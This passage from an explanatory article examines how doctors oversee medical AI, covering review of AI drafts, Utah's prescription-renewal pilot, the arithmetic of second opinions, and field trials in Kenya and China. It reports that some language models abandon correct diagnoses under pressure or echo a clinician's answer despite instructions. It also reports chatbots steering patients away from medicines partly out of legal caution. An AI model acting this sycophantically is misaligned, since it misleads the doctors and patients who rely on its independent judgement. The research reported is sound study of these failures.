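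Doctors change advice on urgency much more often than they improved g-AMIE's diagnoses. *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety* covers 15,196 calls in which nurses on a telephone advice line, using triage software, consulted an emergency doctor. The software had recommended immediate care in 73% of the calls. Of all the calls, the doctor agreed with the software's recommendation in 56%, lowered the urgency in 34% and raised it in 10% (1,517 calls). Review can therefore send people home as well as to hospital, though these figures don't show who was right in each case.

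### Errors that get past the reviewer

Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages to find out how many errors reviewers miss. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the study, in which 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 messages with a draft reply attached. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors removed the errors before "sending" the replies.

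On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors missed each error. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

If roughly 70% of the faulty drafts went out with their error and roughly 40% went out untouched, then doctors edited about 30% of them but left the error in. A clinic that counts edits to check whether its doctors are reading carefully would record those edits as successful reviews.

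In live use, doctors seem less willing to send AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in hospital pilots clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited them first. One reason is that the drafts often miss the patient's circumstances. *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (Patient Care Online, 2026) reports this finding from a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study were also working in a simulation, with no patient to harm, so their error rate may not carry over to a clinic, though a clinic has more interruptions.

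Reviewers catch many more errors when they have something to compare the draft with. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone checking a dictated note can often go back to what the speaker said. A doctor checking a reply about a drug dose has to find the prescription in the patient's record, and has little reason to look when the draft reads well.

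Omissions are harder to catch in either case. g-AMIE's screen puts the transcript next to the note, which helps reviewers catch invented or distorted details but not questions the chatbot never asked. In the trial, g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs that the scenario writers had listed, more than either human group did. Good doctors don't ask about every possible sign, but a reviewer could easily read a tidy note on stomach pain without noticing that nobody had asked about weight loss.

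A clinic could repeat Biro and colleagues' test on its own doctors by adding drafts with known errors to the review queue, as long as the software stops those drafts from reaching a patient. The clinic would then know how many of the errors its doctors catch.

### Supervising while the patient is still typing

Doctors are more closely involved in conversations with Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan. Patients can choose to talk to it about many complaints, but Alan excludes high-risk conversations. Vedadi and colleagues report that Alan assigns each conversation to a general practitioner, who must rate every reply within 15 minutes. The doctor can edit a reply or take over, and at the end reads the whole transcript and writes the patient a summary.

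This is looser than sign-off, because a patient may read a wrong reply before the doctor does. But the doctor can correct it within minutes and can ask questions the chatbot left out, which g-AMIE's reviewers could not do. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée and colleagues, 2024) reports a three-week trial in which Mo handled 298 complete conversations, and general practitioners rated 95% of them good or excellent. However, a doctor has to be on duty whenever the chatbot is in use, which Vedadi and colleagues give as their reason for separating the interview from the review.

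### Reviewing less as cases accumulate

Utah has agreed to a plan that would reduce the doctor's role step by step. In January 2026, the company Doctronic opened a chatbot service there that renews existing prescriptions. The software makes no new diagnosis, but it has to judge whether the patient's condition still calls for the drug and whether anything has changed. The law normally reserves that decision for licensed professionals. Constantin (2026) explains in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that Utah officials used a "regulatory sandbox", which lets them waive such laws for a trial period.

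The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database and asks about symptoms, side effects, allergies and other medicines. It can renew 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor.

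The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

| Phase | Patients | What a doctor reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
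| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The pilot was still in phase one seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The article describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, which is less than the signed terms require. The agreement ran for 12 months from signing and allows one extension of up to 12 months.

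In the first five months of the pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. Agreement rose to 97% when approval by either doctor was counted. That figure is generous because the second doctor saw only cases in which the first had objected. The second review could only raise agreement, and it could not catch renewals that the first doctor had wrongly approved.

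The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and in 31% of these the doctor thought it had been too cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would save patients time, but the system in use would then differ slightly from the one doctors reviewed in phase one. The reviewers are Doctronic's own doctors, and the state has started an independent review.

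#### The dispute over the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on doctors' licences, called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter of 20 April and complained that it had learned of the agreement late. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce argues in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot is safe because a doctor reviews every refill decision before it takes effect. That is a fair answer for phase one, but it won't apply once phase two starts. State officials and the board have since set up a joint working group.

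The American College of Physicians objects to the later phases in particular. It argues that a refill request can give a doctor a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, and it is concerned about any plan for AI to approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time. The reviewing doctor's view is also limited, because it depends largely on what the software has collected. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record.

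*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page on the pilot, reports that about three months in, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state. Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in cases where its AI and doctors disagreed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

#### How much a clean record proves

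Small numbers say little about rare errors. If 250 renewals contain no serious error, a standard statistical rule puts the highest plausible error rate at about

3 ÷ 250 = 1.2%.

After 1,250 clean renewals the limit falls to 0.24%, or about 1 in 400. If that were the true rate and the service grew to 10,000 renewals a month, about 25 a month would contain a serious error. A 5% sample would include one or two of them, and a 10% sample two or three. The reviewer would still have to notice the error, and the patient would already have the drug. Sampling can show that a system has become much worse, but it protects very few individual patients.

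### Showing the result to everyone at once

Without sign-off, the patient could see the result at the same time as the doctor, or sooner. Americans already receive their test results this way because a federal law, the 21st Century Cures Act, requires their instant release, as *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* notes.

Steitz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 8,139 patients and caregivers who had looked at test results online at four US academic medical centres, and 96% wanted results immediately, even if their doctor hadn't reviewed them. Seeing the result first made 16.5% of those with an abnormal result more worried, compared with 5.0% of those with a normal one. Fewer than one in five of the people invited responded, and all respondents used an online portal, so the survey may overstate how popular immediate release is.

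In an earlier study at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Steitz and colleagues (2021) found that after immediate release of test results began, patients saw about 40% of results before their doctor did, up from about 10%. The number of messages that patients sent doctors soon after looking at a result roughly doubled.

A test result such as a potassium level is usually correct, and the patient's difficulty is knowing what it means, whereas an AI-generated diagnosis is an interpretation that may be wrong. People who are happy to see a number before their doctor comments might feel differently about seeing an AI-generated diagnosis of cancer. In practice, early access to a result can also lead to an early diagnosis, because a patient can paste the result into a chatbot the evening it arrives, before any doctor has looked at it.

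A clinic that runs its own AI tool can release urgent warnings at once and hold only the reassuring results for a doctor to review. Suppose 1,000 patients use the tool, 20 of them need hospital care that day, and the AI recognises 16 of the 20. If everyone sees the result at once, 16 get the right advice immediately and 4 are falsely reassured. If a doctor signs off every result first and catches half of the AI's misses, 18 get the right advice, but all 18 wait for the review. If the clinic holds only the reassuring results, 16 get the right advice immediately, 2 get it after the review, and 2 are still missed.

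Under this compromise, false alarms also go out unchecked, so some people will go to an emergency department unnecessarily. No trial seems to have compared these three arrangements, but the compromise fits the earlier evidence that false reassurance is the error least likely to bring a patient to a doctor.

### When the draft is a forecast

Some software produces a computed prognosis, an estimate of how a patient's condition will develop, such as a 20% chance of a heart attack within ten years. Requiring a doctor's approval is a weaker safeguard for a prognosis than for a diagnosis, because the doctor has much less to check it against. An X-ray the same day may show clear lungs and cast doubt on a draft diagnosis of pneumonia, but nothing the doctor can examine that day will show that the 20% estimate is wrong.

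Even waiting ten years hardly helps with a single patient. Suppose the doctor thinks it equally likely that the true risk is 20%, as the software estimates, or 30%. If the patient has no heart attack, the chance that the software was right becomes

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 53%.

If the patient does have one, it becomes 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 40%. Either way, the doctor has learned little.

The error can be detected only across a group of patients. If 100 people each have a true risk of 20%, between 12 and 28 of them will usually have heart attacks, so 35 would be a clear sign that the estimate was too low. Few doctors follow 100 such patients for ten years. Treatment also affects the count. A patient who takes a statin because of the warning may avoid a heart attack, which makes a good forecast look wrong. In intensive care, a bleak estimate may lead doctors to stop treatment, and the patient's death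 then seems to confirm the estimate.

The doctor can still check what went into the calculation. The software may have counted a smoker as a non-smoker, or used a blood pressure reading from before treatment. Its developers may have tested it only on people much younger than this patient. If the doctor finds such a fault, they have a good reason to withhold the figure or rerun the calculation. But changing 20% to 30% only because 20% feels too low replaces it with another number that nobody can check today.

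A wrong forecast can still change what a doctor recommends at the time, as wrong estimates of cancer risk did with the trainee radiologists. Much of the checking of prognoses therefore has to happen before doctors use the tool, in studies that compare its forecasts with actual outcomes in large groups of patients.

Sign-off, unlike immediate release, lets the doctor ask patients whether they want to know a survival figure before they read it in a message.

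## When a second opinion cuts errors and when it adds them

A doctor might see an AI-generated diagnosis on a patient's phone or in a draft that needs sign-off. Either way, the diagnosis matters mostly when the doctor would have reached a different one. Whether it reduces errors in those cases depends on how often the doctor and the AI would each have been right and on how the doctor responds.

### The arithmetic

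Four numbers give a first estimate:

- b is the share of cases that only the doctor gets wrong.
- a is the share of cases that only the AI gets wrong.
- r is the chance that a doctor who would have been wrong alone adopts the AI's right suggestion.
- s is the chance that a doctor who would have been right alone switches to the AI's wrong suggestion.

Rescues make up b × r of all cases, and harmful switches make up a × s. Seeing the AI's answer reduces wrong diagnoses only if

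b × r > a × s.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals measure a and b before adopting an AI tool. Doctors and the AI would diagnose the same cases separately, and evaluators would mark both against an agreed answer. The paper gives an invented example with 1,000 cases.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 84.5% | 6.0% (a) |
| Doctor wrong | 8.0% (b) | 1.5% (shared errors) |

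Per 1,000 patients, the doctor alone makes 95 errors and the AI alone makes 75. If r is 0.5 and s is 0.3, the doctor adopts the right answer in 40 of the 80 cases that only the AI got right, and gives up the right answer in 18 of the 60 that only the AI got wrong. The doctor then makes 73 errors, 22 fewer than when working alone.

If r is 0.2 and s is 0.4, there are 16 rescues and 24 harmful switches, so the doctor makes 8 more errors than before. The AI is equally accurate in both examples, and more accurate than the doctor. The examples differ in how well the doctor tells good suggestions from bad ones.

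The better the AI, the more mistakes a doctor can make in judging its advice before the advice stops helping. In this example, b is 1.33 times a, so the advice helps as long as s is less than 1.33 times r. If b were 4% and a were 12%, s would have to be less than a third of r for the advice to help.

The number of errors can also fall while serious harm rises. Suppose that 2 of the 40 rescues in the favourable example prevent a death or lasting injury, while 5 of the 18 harmful switches cause one. There would still be 22 fewer errors, but 3 more deaths or lasting injuries. Amoei and colleagues therefore recommend a separate, stricter limit for errors that could cause serious harm.

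### How often doctors take good and bad advice

Researchers don't seem to have measured r and s for diagnoses that patients bring. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, errors in the AI's advice lowered trained doctors' scores by 14 points, which suggests that s can be well above zero.

Rough figures from real visits come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. In 2024, clinical officers could press a button to have OpenAI's GPT-4o comment on their notes. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of doctors review 1,469 visits in which clinical officers had requested these comments.

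The panel found a safety problem in the clinician's first notes in 547 visits, most often an unsuitable drug or a missing diagnosis. After seeing the AI's comments, clinicians fixed all or part of the problem in 118 of those visits (22%). The AI gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and clinicians followed at least part of it in 67 of those (58%).

If r were 0.22 and s were 0.58 in Amoei and colleagues' example, the AI would add about 17 errors per 1,000 patients. At Penda, helpful changes still outnumbered harmful ones by 118 to 67, because risky notes were almost five times as common as harmful advice. So an AI can help even when doctors are more likely to accept its bad advice than its good advice, if the bad advice is rare enough.

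The 58% figure probably overestimates s. When the researchers rechecked the advice reviewers had flagged as a major concern, they found mostly omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already chosen. A clinician who keeps that treatment has not switched from right to wrong. The figures also cover treatment, not just diagnosis, and follow-up found no patient harmed by the advice.

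Other studies come closer to a best case. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* tested doctors with and without AI suggestions on difficult written kidney cases. Doctors with suggestions included the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for those without, who had no other reference sources either. Doctors with suggestions also rarely switched from a right answer to a wrong one. But OpenAI's GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%, so doctors missed or rejected many correct suggestions that could have fixed their errors.

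#### The average effect

Averages across studies are hard to interpret. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians with and without an LLM. Only two contributed to the combined estimate of diagnostic accuracy, and its plausible range ran from about one-twelfth as many correct answers with the AI to 33 times as many. Two studies that scored diagnosis and treatment decisions together showed an average gain of 4.9 percentage points, but the predicted effect in a new setting ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

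The effect is uncertain partly because there are few studies, but it should also differ from clinic to clinic. A tool that helps a tired junior doctor avoid a mistake at night could distract a specialist who already knows the answer.

Doctors with AI don't always beat the AI working alone, as Wang and colleagues also found. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, not all of them medical. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In Amoei and colleagues' example, even with the favourable values of r and s, the doctor makes 73 errors after seeing the AI's answers, barely fewer than the 75 the AI makes alone.

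### Why errors overlap

If a doctor and an AI made mistakes independently of each other, the doctor's overall error rate would say nothing about which cases the AI gets wrong. Multiplying the two rates would then give the expected share of shared errors. In Amoei and colleagues' example, that is

9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71%.

In the example, the doctor and the AI are both wrong about 1.5% of patients, about twice as many as if their errors were independent. They tend to fail on the same patients, so the clinic can't treat them as two independent checks.

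Software engineers once hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail at different times, so that one could cover for another. Amoei and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 versions. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, and some patients are harder to diagnose. In breast screening, for example, cancers that radiologists find hard to diagnose are also hard for AI. LLMs may also reproduce doctors' habitual mistakes from the medical text they are trained on.

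Even so, doctors and models make different enough errors that combining their opinions can help. Amoei and colleagues cite Zöller and colleagues (2025), who compared doctors and LLMs on the same 2,133 written cases. Doctors' errors differed more from models' errors than models' errors differed from one another. A patient who gets the same answer from two chatbots may therefore learn less than one who asks a chatbot and a doctor.

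*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compares senior doctors with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 cases of rare bone and joint disease. Most senior doctors were wrong in 17 cases, and the model was right in 13 of those and wrong in the other 4. The model was also right in every case that most senior doctors got right, so its advice had little chance to mislead them as a group. With the model's help, the number of cases in which most senior doctors were wrong fell from 17 to 7, but those 7 included 3 of the 4 that the model had also got wrong. An LLM trained on text about all these rare diseases has an advantage in diagnosing them, so there is little reason to expect the same pattern for the coughs and headaches a family doctor sees.

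An AI whose errors differ from the doctor's is not always better, though. Two AIs might each get 75 of the 1,000 cases wrong, but the first shares 15 of its errors with the doctor, as in the example above, and the second shares 55.

| | First AI (15 shared errors) | Second AI (55 shared errors) |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5, s = 0.3 | 22 fewer errors | 14 fewer errors |
| r = 0.2, s = 0.4 | 8 more errors | No change |

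The first AI disagrees with the doctor more often, so it has more chances both to help and to mislead. The extra disagreements help a doctor who is more likely to accept right suggestions than wrong ones. If the reverse is true, the doctor would be better off with the AI that disagrees less.

Shared errors are rare, so measuring the overlap precisely takes many cases, and doctors would have to agree on the right answer to each one. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if its shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected from independent errors. At the error rates in their example, a tool with independent errors would pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. They know of no hospital that has published such a breakdown for an LLM and its own doctors.

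### When the second opinion is an echo

A doctor's diagnosis can also influence the AI's, and their agreement is then weak evidence that the diagnosis is right. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 that they had set up to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. A randomly chosen group of doctors saw the AI's opinion first. The others wrote down their own diagnoses, then pasted them into the system with the case.

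The researchers later examined 29 cases from each group. The AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI answered first, compared with 48% when it answered second. The AI had instructions to disregard the doctor's answers and analyse the case independently. The researchers planned this comparison only after the trial, and the samples were small, but the difference is large.

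In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on a larger scale. They gave 61 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine to eight models, some at several reasoning settings, making 21 versions in all. Each version diagnosed every case first from the description alone, then with an expert's list of possible diagnoses, and then with a misleading list that left out the right one.

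The expert list raised the rate at which the models included the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of that gain probably came from copying, since the right answer was on the list. The misleading list lowered the rate by an average of 5.4 points, though GPT-4o lost 29.8 points and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without extended reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points with it.

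A model that is less likely to accept wrong corrections may also be less likely to accept right ones. Lopez and colleagues also challenged the models' answers. GPT-4o dropped a wrong diagnosis every time the researchers argued for the right one, but it also dropped a right diagnosis 97% of the time when they argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with extended reasoning dropped a right diagnosis only about 6% to 7% of the time, but it corrected a wrong one only about 27% of the time. When a model comes to agree with a doctor, the doctor can't tell from the agreement alone whether it reflects new support for the diagnosis or just the doctor's pushing.

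This could turn a patient's chatbot answer into false confirmation. In the earlier example of patients with a sore calf, a chatbot named a clot for 8 of the 10 people who had one and 38 of the 190 who didn't, which made the chance of a clot about 17%. Suppose the doctor asks a second AI that is equally accurate, makes its errors independently and hasn't seen the first answer. It would also name a clot for an average of 6.4 of the 8 and 7.6 of the 38. When both AIs suggest a clot, the chance is

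6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 7.6) ≈ 46%.

But if the doctor types in the chatbot's answer and the second AI repeats it, the chance is still 17%. The doctor sees two AIs agree in both situations, so they could easily mistake the 17% chance for 46%.

The researchers tested the effect of clinicians' reasoning, not of answers that patients had brought from another chatbot, which a model might give less weight. Asking the doctor's AI before mentioning the patient's result keeps that result from influencing the AI's answer and has no drawback. Lopez and colleagues recommend this order for models that tend to agree. They also found that adding a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" restored most or all of the accuracy lost to a misleading list in the three models they tried.

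### Losing the skill to disagree

A doctor who relies on AI for years might get worse at diagnosing without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards.

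The study compared two periods and didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Spotting a growth on a moving image is also a different skill from deciding whether a chatbot's list of diagnoses makes sense.

If diagnostic skill declines in the same way, doctors will make more mistakes when working alone, including some that the AI also makes. They will probably also abandon correct diagnoses for the AI's wrong ones more often, because an out-of-practice doctor is less able to see why a suggestion is wrong. But the AI will also be right more often when the doctor is wrong, so a clinic could report that the AI corrected more mistakes each year while its doctors were getting worse. The clinic would have to test its doctors without the AI from time to time to notice the decline.

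### Judging before looking

Amoei and colleagues recommend that, in every case, doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. This should make it harder for a wrong suggestion to shape the doctor's first impression. A clinic also needs that record to count how often doctors correct a mistake after seeing the AI's diagnosis, and how often they switch from a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

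There is little evidence that doctors make better diagnoses when they judge a case before seeing the AI's opinion. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% overall and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors with only conventional references scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second. In an analysis of 52 clinical studies, whose abstract appears in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, gains were also larger when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they judged first.

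One possible reason is that doctors who have committed to an answer are less likely to change it, whether the change would be right or wrong. If judging first lowers s from 0.3 to 0.2 and r from 0.5 to 0.35, the AI in Amoei and colleagues' example would prevent 16 errors per 1,000 patients instead of 22. With a poor AI, where b is 4% and a is 12%, the same changes would reduce the added errors from 16 to 10 per 1,000.

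The AI still helped Everett and colleagues' second group, whose scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The doctors might have gained more if the AI hadn't seen their answers. A system could let the doctor and the AI work separately and show each answer only when both have finished.

When a patient opens the visit with a chatbot's diagnosis, the doctor can't form an opinion before hearing it, but can still take a full history before reading the rest of the chatbot's list. Telling doctors to stop and question their first idea may not be enough. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2014 trial in which such training did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

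### Choosing which cases to check

Doctors can't examine every AI result closely, so Amoei and colleagues suggest that reviewers concentrate on cases with warning signs. Some signs are in the AI's output, such as an unsourced claim, agreement with a dangerous assumption, or different answers to the same case on two runs. Others concern the patient, such as a rare disease, unusual symptoms or an urgent condition.

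In the example with 75 AI errors in 1,000 cases, a random check of 100 cases would include seven or eight errors. If the warning signs picked out 100 cases that contained 30 of the errors, reviewers could find four times as many in the same time. These numbers are invented, and Amoei and colleagues say that using the warning signs to choose cases still needs to be compared with ordinary review. This method would miss a plausible, consistent mistake about a patient who seems to have a common illness.

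Another option is to show doctors the AI's answer only when they are unsure. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a talk in which Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School proposed this. His team had studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but seeing its answers did not improve their readings on average because they gave those answers too little weight. The AI's answers helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and made results worse when the AI was unsure.

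This would spare doctors many distractions in easy cases. But a doctor who is confidently wrong would never see the suggestion that could have helped, and doctors' confidence is often a poor guide to their accuracy. The AI's confidence can be just as misleading, as it was in the psychiatric triage test.

### Asking a second doctor

When the doctor and the AI disagree, Amoei and colleagues would send the case to another doctor who judges it independently. In their example, this would happen in at least 140 of the 1,000 cases, 80 in which only the first doctor is wrong and 60 in which only the AI is. If the second doctor's answer is final, it reduces errors as long as it is right more often than the first doctor's, which is in

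60 ÷ 140 ≈ 43%

of these cases. To do better than simply following the AI, the second doctor has to be right in more than 57%. Disagreements are probably harder than average cases, but both targets seem within reach. A second doctor who was right in 70% of them would leave 42 errors. With the 15 shared errors, the total would be 57, compared with 95 for the first doctor alone.

This calculation depends on the second doctor being independent. A doctor who reads both earlier opinions first may side with whichever sounds more confident. A final reviewer can also make the result worse, as the doctors who edited g-AMIE's drafts sometimes did. The method can't catch cases in which the first doctor and the AI make the same wrong diagnosis, because those cases never reach the second doctor. There will be more of them if the AI has seen the first doctor's answer and copies it.

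A clinic with 100 patients a day would need a second doctor for at least 14 of them. To limit the extra work, it could start by getting second opinions only on disagreements about dangerous conditions, and leave the rest to the doctor who saw the patient.

### Letting the AI check the doctor

At a Penda clinic, a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound through the stethoscope while examining an infant. Michigan Public (2026) reports that an AI tool helped Njeri recognise it as a possible heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," Njeri says. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

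The tool, AI Consult, was a new version of Penda's AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. Clinicians no longer have to ask for advice, because GPT-4o checks their notes when they finish a part, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means it found no concern. A yellow bell marks advice the clinician can choose to open. A red alert marks a serious risk, and the clinician must read and acknowledge it before continuing.

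Because the clinician has already made a decision, the AI has less chance to shape their first impression. The AI also interrupts only when it finds a problem, so clinicians don't have to read a list of diagnoses for every cold. But it has access only to what the clinician has written down, so if the recorded history is wrong, it may approve a diagnosis that fits the error.

Penda first considered running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and felt awkward about changing it. Patients who ask a chatbot to check a doctor's plan after the visit create the same difficulty, and they may be able to tell the chatbot only what they remember.

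Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors who rated the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the researchers work for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the model.

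Clinicians may also have learned from the alerts rather than lost skill. The share of visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study. But some clinicians may just have learned to write notes that don't trigger an alert, since a missing vital sign was enough to cause one.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial that tested whether patients did better. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts reviewed 2,000 of the visits. The odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the AI, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The experts relied on the notes, which were also more complete with the AI,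 so their ratings may overstate how much the care itself improved.

Patients' results did not clearly improve. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate was about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients in the AI group, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

About 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, so even a much better diagnosis could rarely change the outcome within two weeks. The trial was also too small to show whether the AI prevents or causes rare but serious harm. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions or deaths to the tool. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

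Clinicians' response to the alerts may also have limited the benefit. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts and judged the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts thought the clinicians' choice was justified in only 28%.

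## What happened when real patients used AI before a visit

At Penda, clinicians used the AI and patients never saw its advice. Three other field studies gave patients a chatbot to use before seeing a doctor. One was at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, one at a primary care clinic in Boston, and one at two teaching hospitals in western China. Because the patients had real complaints, these studies can show whether people use a chatbot when a clinic offers one, whether doctors read what it produces, and whether the visit goes differently.

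### A chatbot link sent with the appointment

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these studies, a randomized experiment with more than 10,000 outpatient visits. Patients at the Sichuan hospital book specialists without a family doctor's referral, and a visit lasts about nine minutes. In June 2025, the researchers sent some patients a link to a chatbot as soon as they had booked online, on average about a day before the visit. Patients could describe their symptoms and get free, personalised information, with a disclaimer that the chatbot did not replace a doctor's advice.

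The researchers randomized both doctors and patients. Of the 179 doctors who saw outpatients during the experiment, they randomly chose 117 to see some patients who had access to the chatbot. The other 62 saw only patients without access. Then, for each appointment with one of the 117 doctors, the researchers randomly decided whether the patient would get the link.

| Patients | Completed visits |
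|---|---|
| Received the link | 5,828 |
| Saw the same 117 doctors without the link | 5,838 |
| Saw the other 62 doctors, none of whose patients had the link | 6,010 |

Comparing the same doctor's patients with and without the link shows the effect of offering the chatbot. Comparing patients without the link across doctors shows whether seeing chatbot users changes how doctors treat their other patients. The doctors did not know about the experiment.

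Patients who were offered the chatbot used it before only 998 of the 5,828 visits (17.1%). Younger patients, men, people with jobs and first-time visitors were more likely to use it. The average patient was 45, and 44% were farmers, so many probably had little experience with such tools.

#### What the chatbot told patients

Two-thirds of patients' messages described symptoms and asked for a diagnosis or a cause. More than 80% of the conversations consisted of one message and one reply. The chatbot often brought up medicines and tests that the patient hadn't mentioned, but it was much more cautious about medicines than about tests.

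| Topic | Patient mentioned it | Chatbot mentioned it | Chatbot recommended it without a caution | Chatbot gave a caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 8.5% | 58.2% | 94.5% | 3.3% |
| Antibiotics | 0.1% | 18.2% | 7.8% | 87.6% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 0.8% | 11.0% | 3.8% | 90.8% |
| Other medicines | 11.4% | 58.9% | 19.1% | 69.7% |

The last two columns are shares of the replies that mentioned the topic. For example, one reply recommended a blood count if a fever lasted beyond the third day, and another advised a patient with tooth pain not to take antibiotics on their own.

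Chen and colleagues call such advice "directional" because it steers patients one way, here towards tests and away from drugs. They attribute this to safeguards that developers build into their models, partly to limit legal risk. A developer could be sued over a drug that harms someone, whereas the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary scan.

To find out whether other models give similar advice, the researchers sent patients' opening messages to six more, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When these models mentioned a test, they recommended it without a caution 92% to 99% of the time. For medicines, the rate ranged from 10% to 56%, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues argue that the rate for medicines wouldn't vary so much if the models were simply following the medical evidence.

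Part of that range comes from wording, however, because GPT-4o often wrote that "the doctor may prescribe" something, which the researchers counted as a recommendation. Some of the caution is also medically sound, such as discouraging patients from treating themselves with antibiotics when the chatbot can't examine them. The comparison shows that many models are similarly cautious, but not how much of this comes from developers' legal worries and how much from ordinary medical prudence.

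#### How the advice changed the doctor's decision

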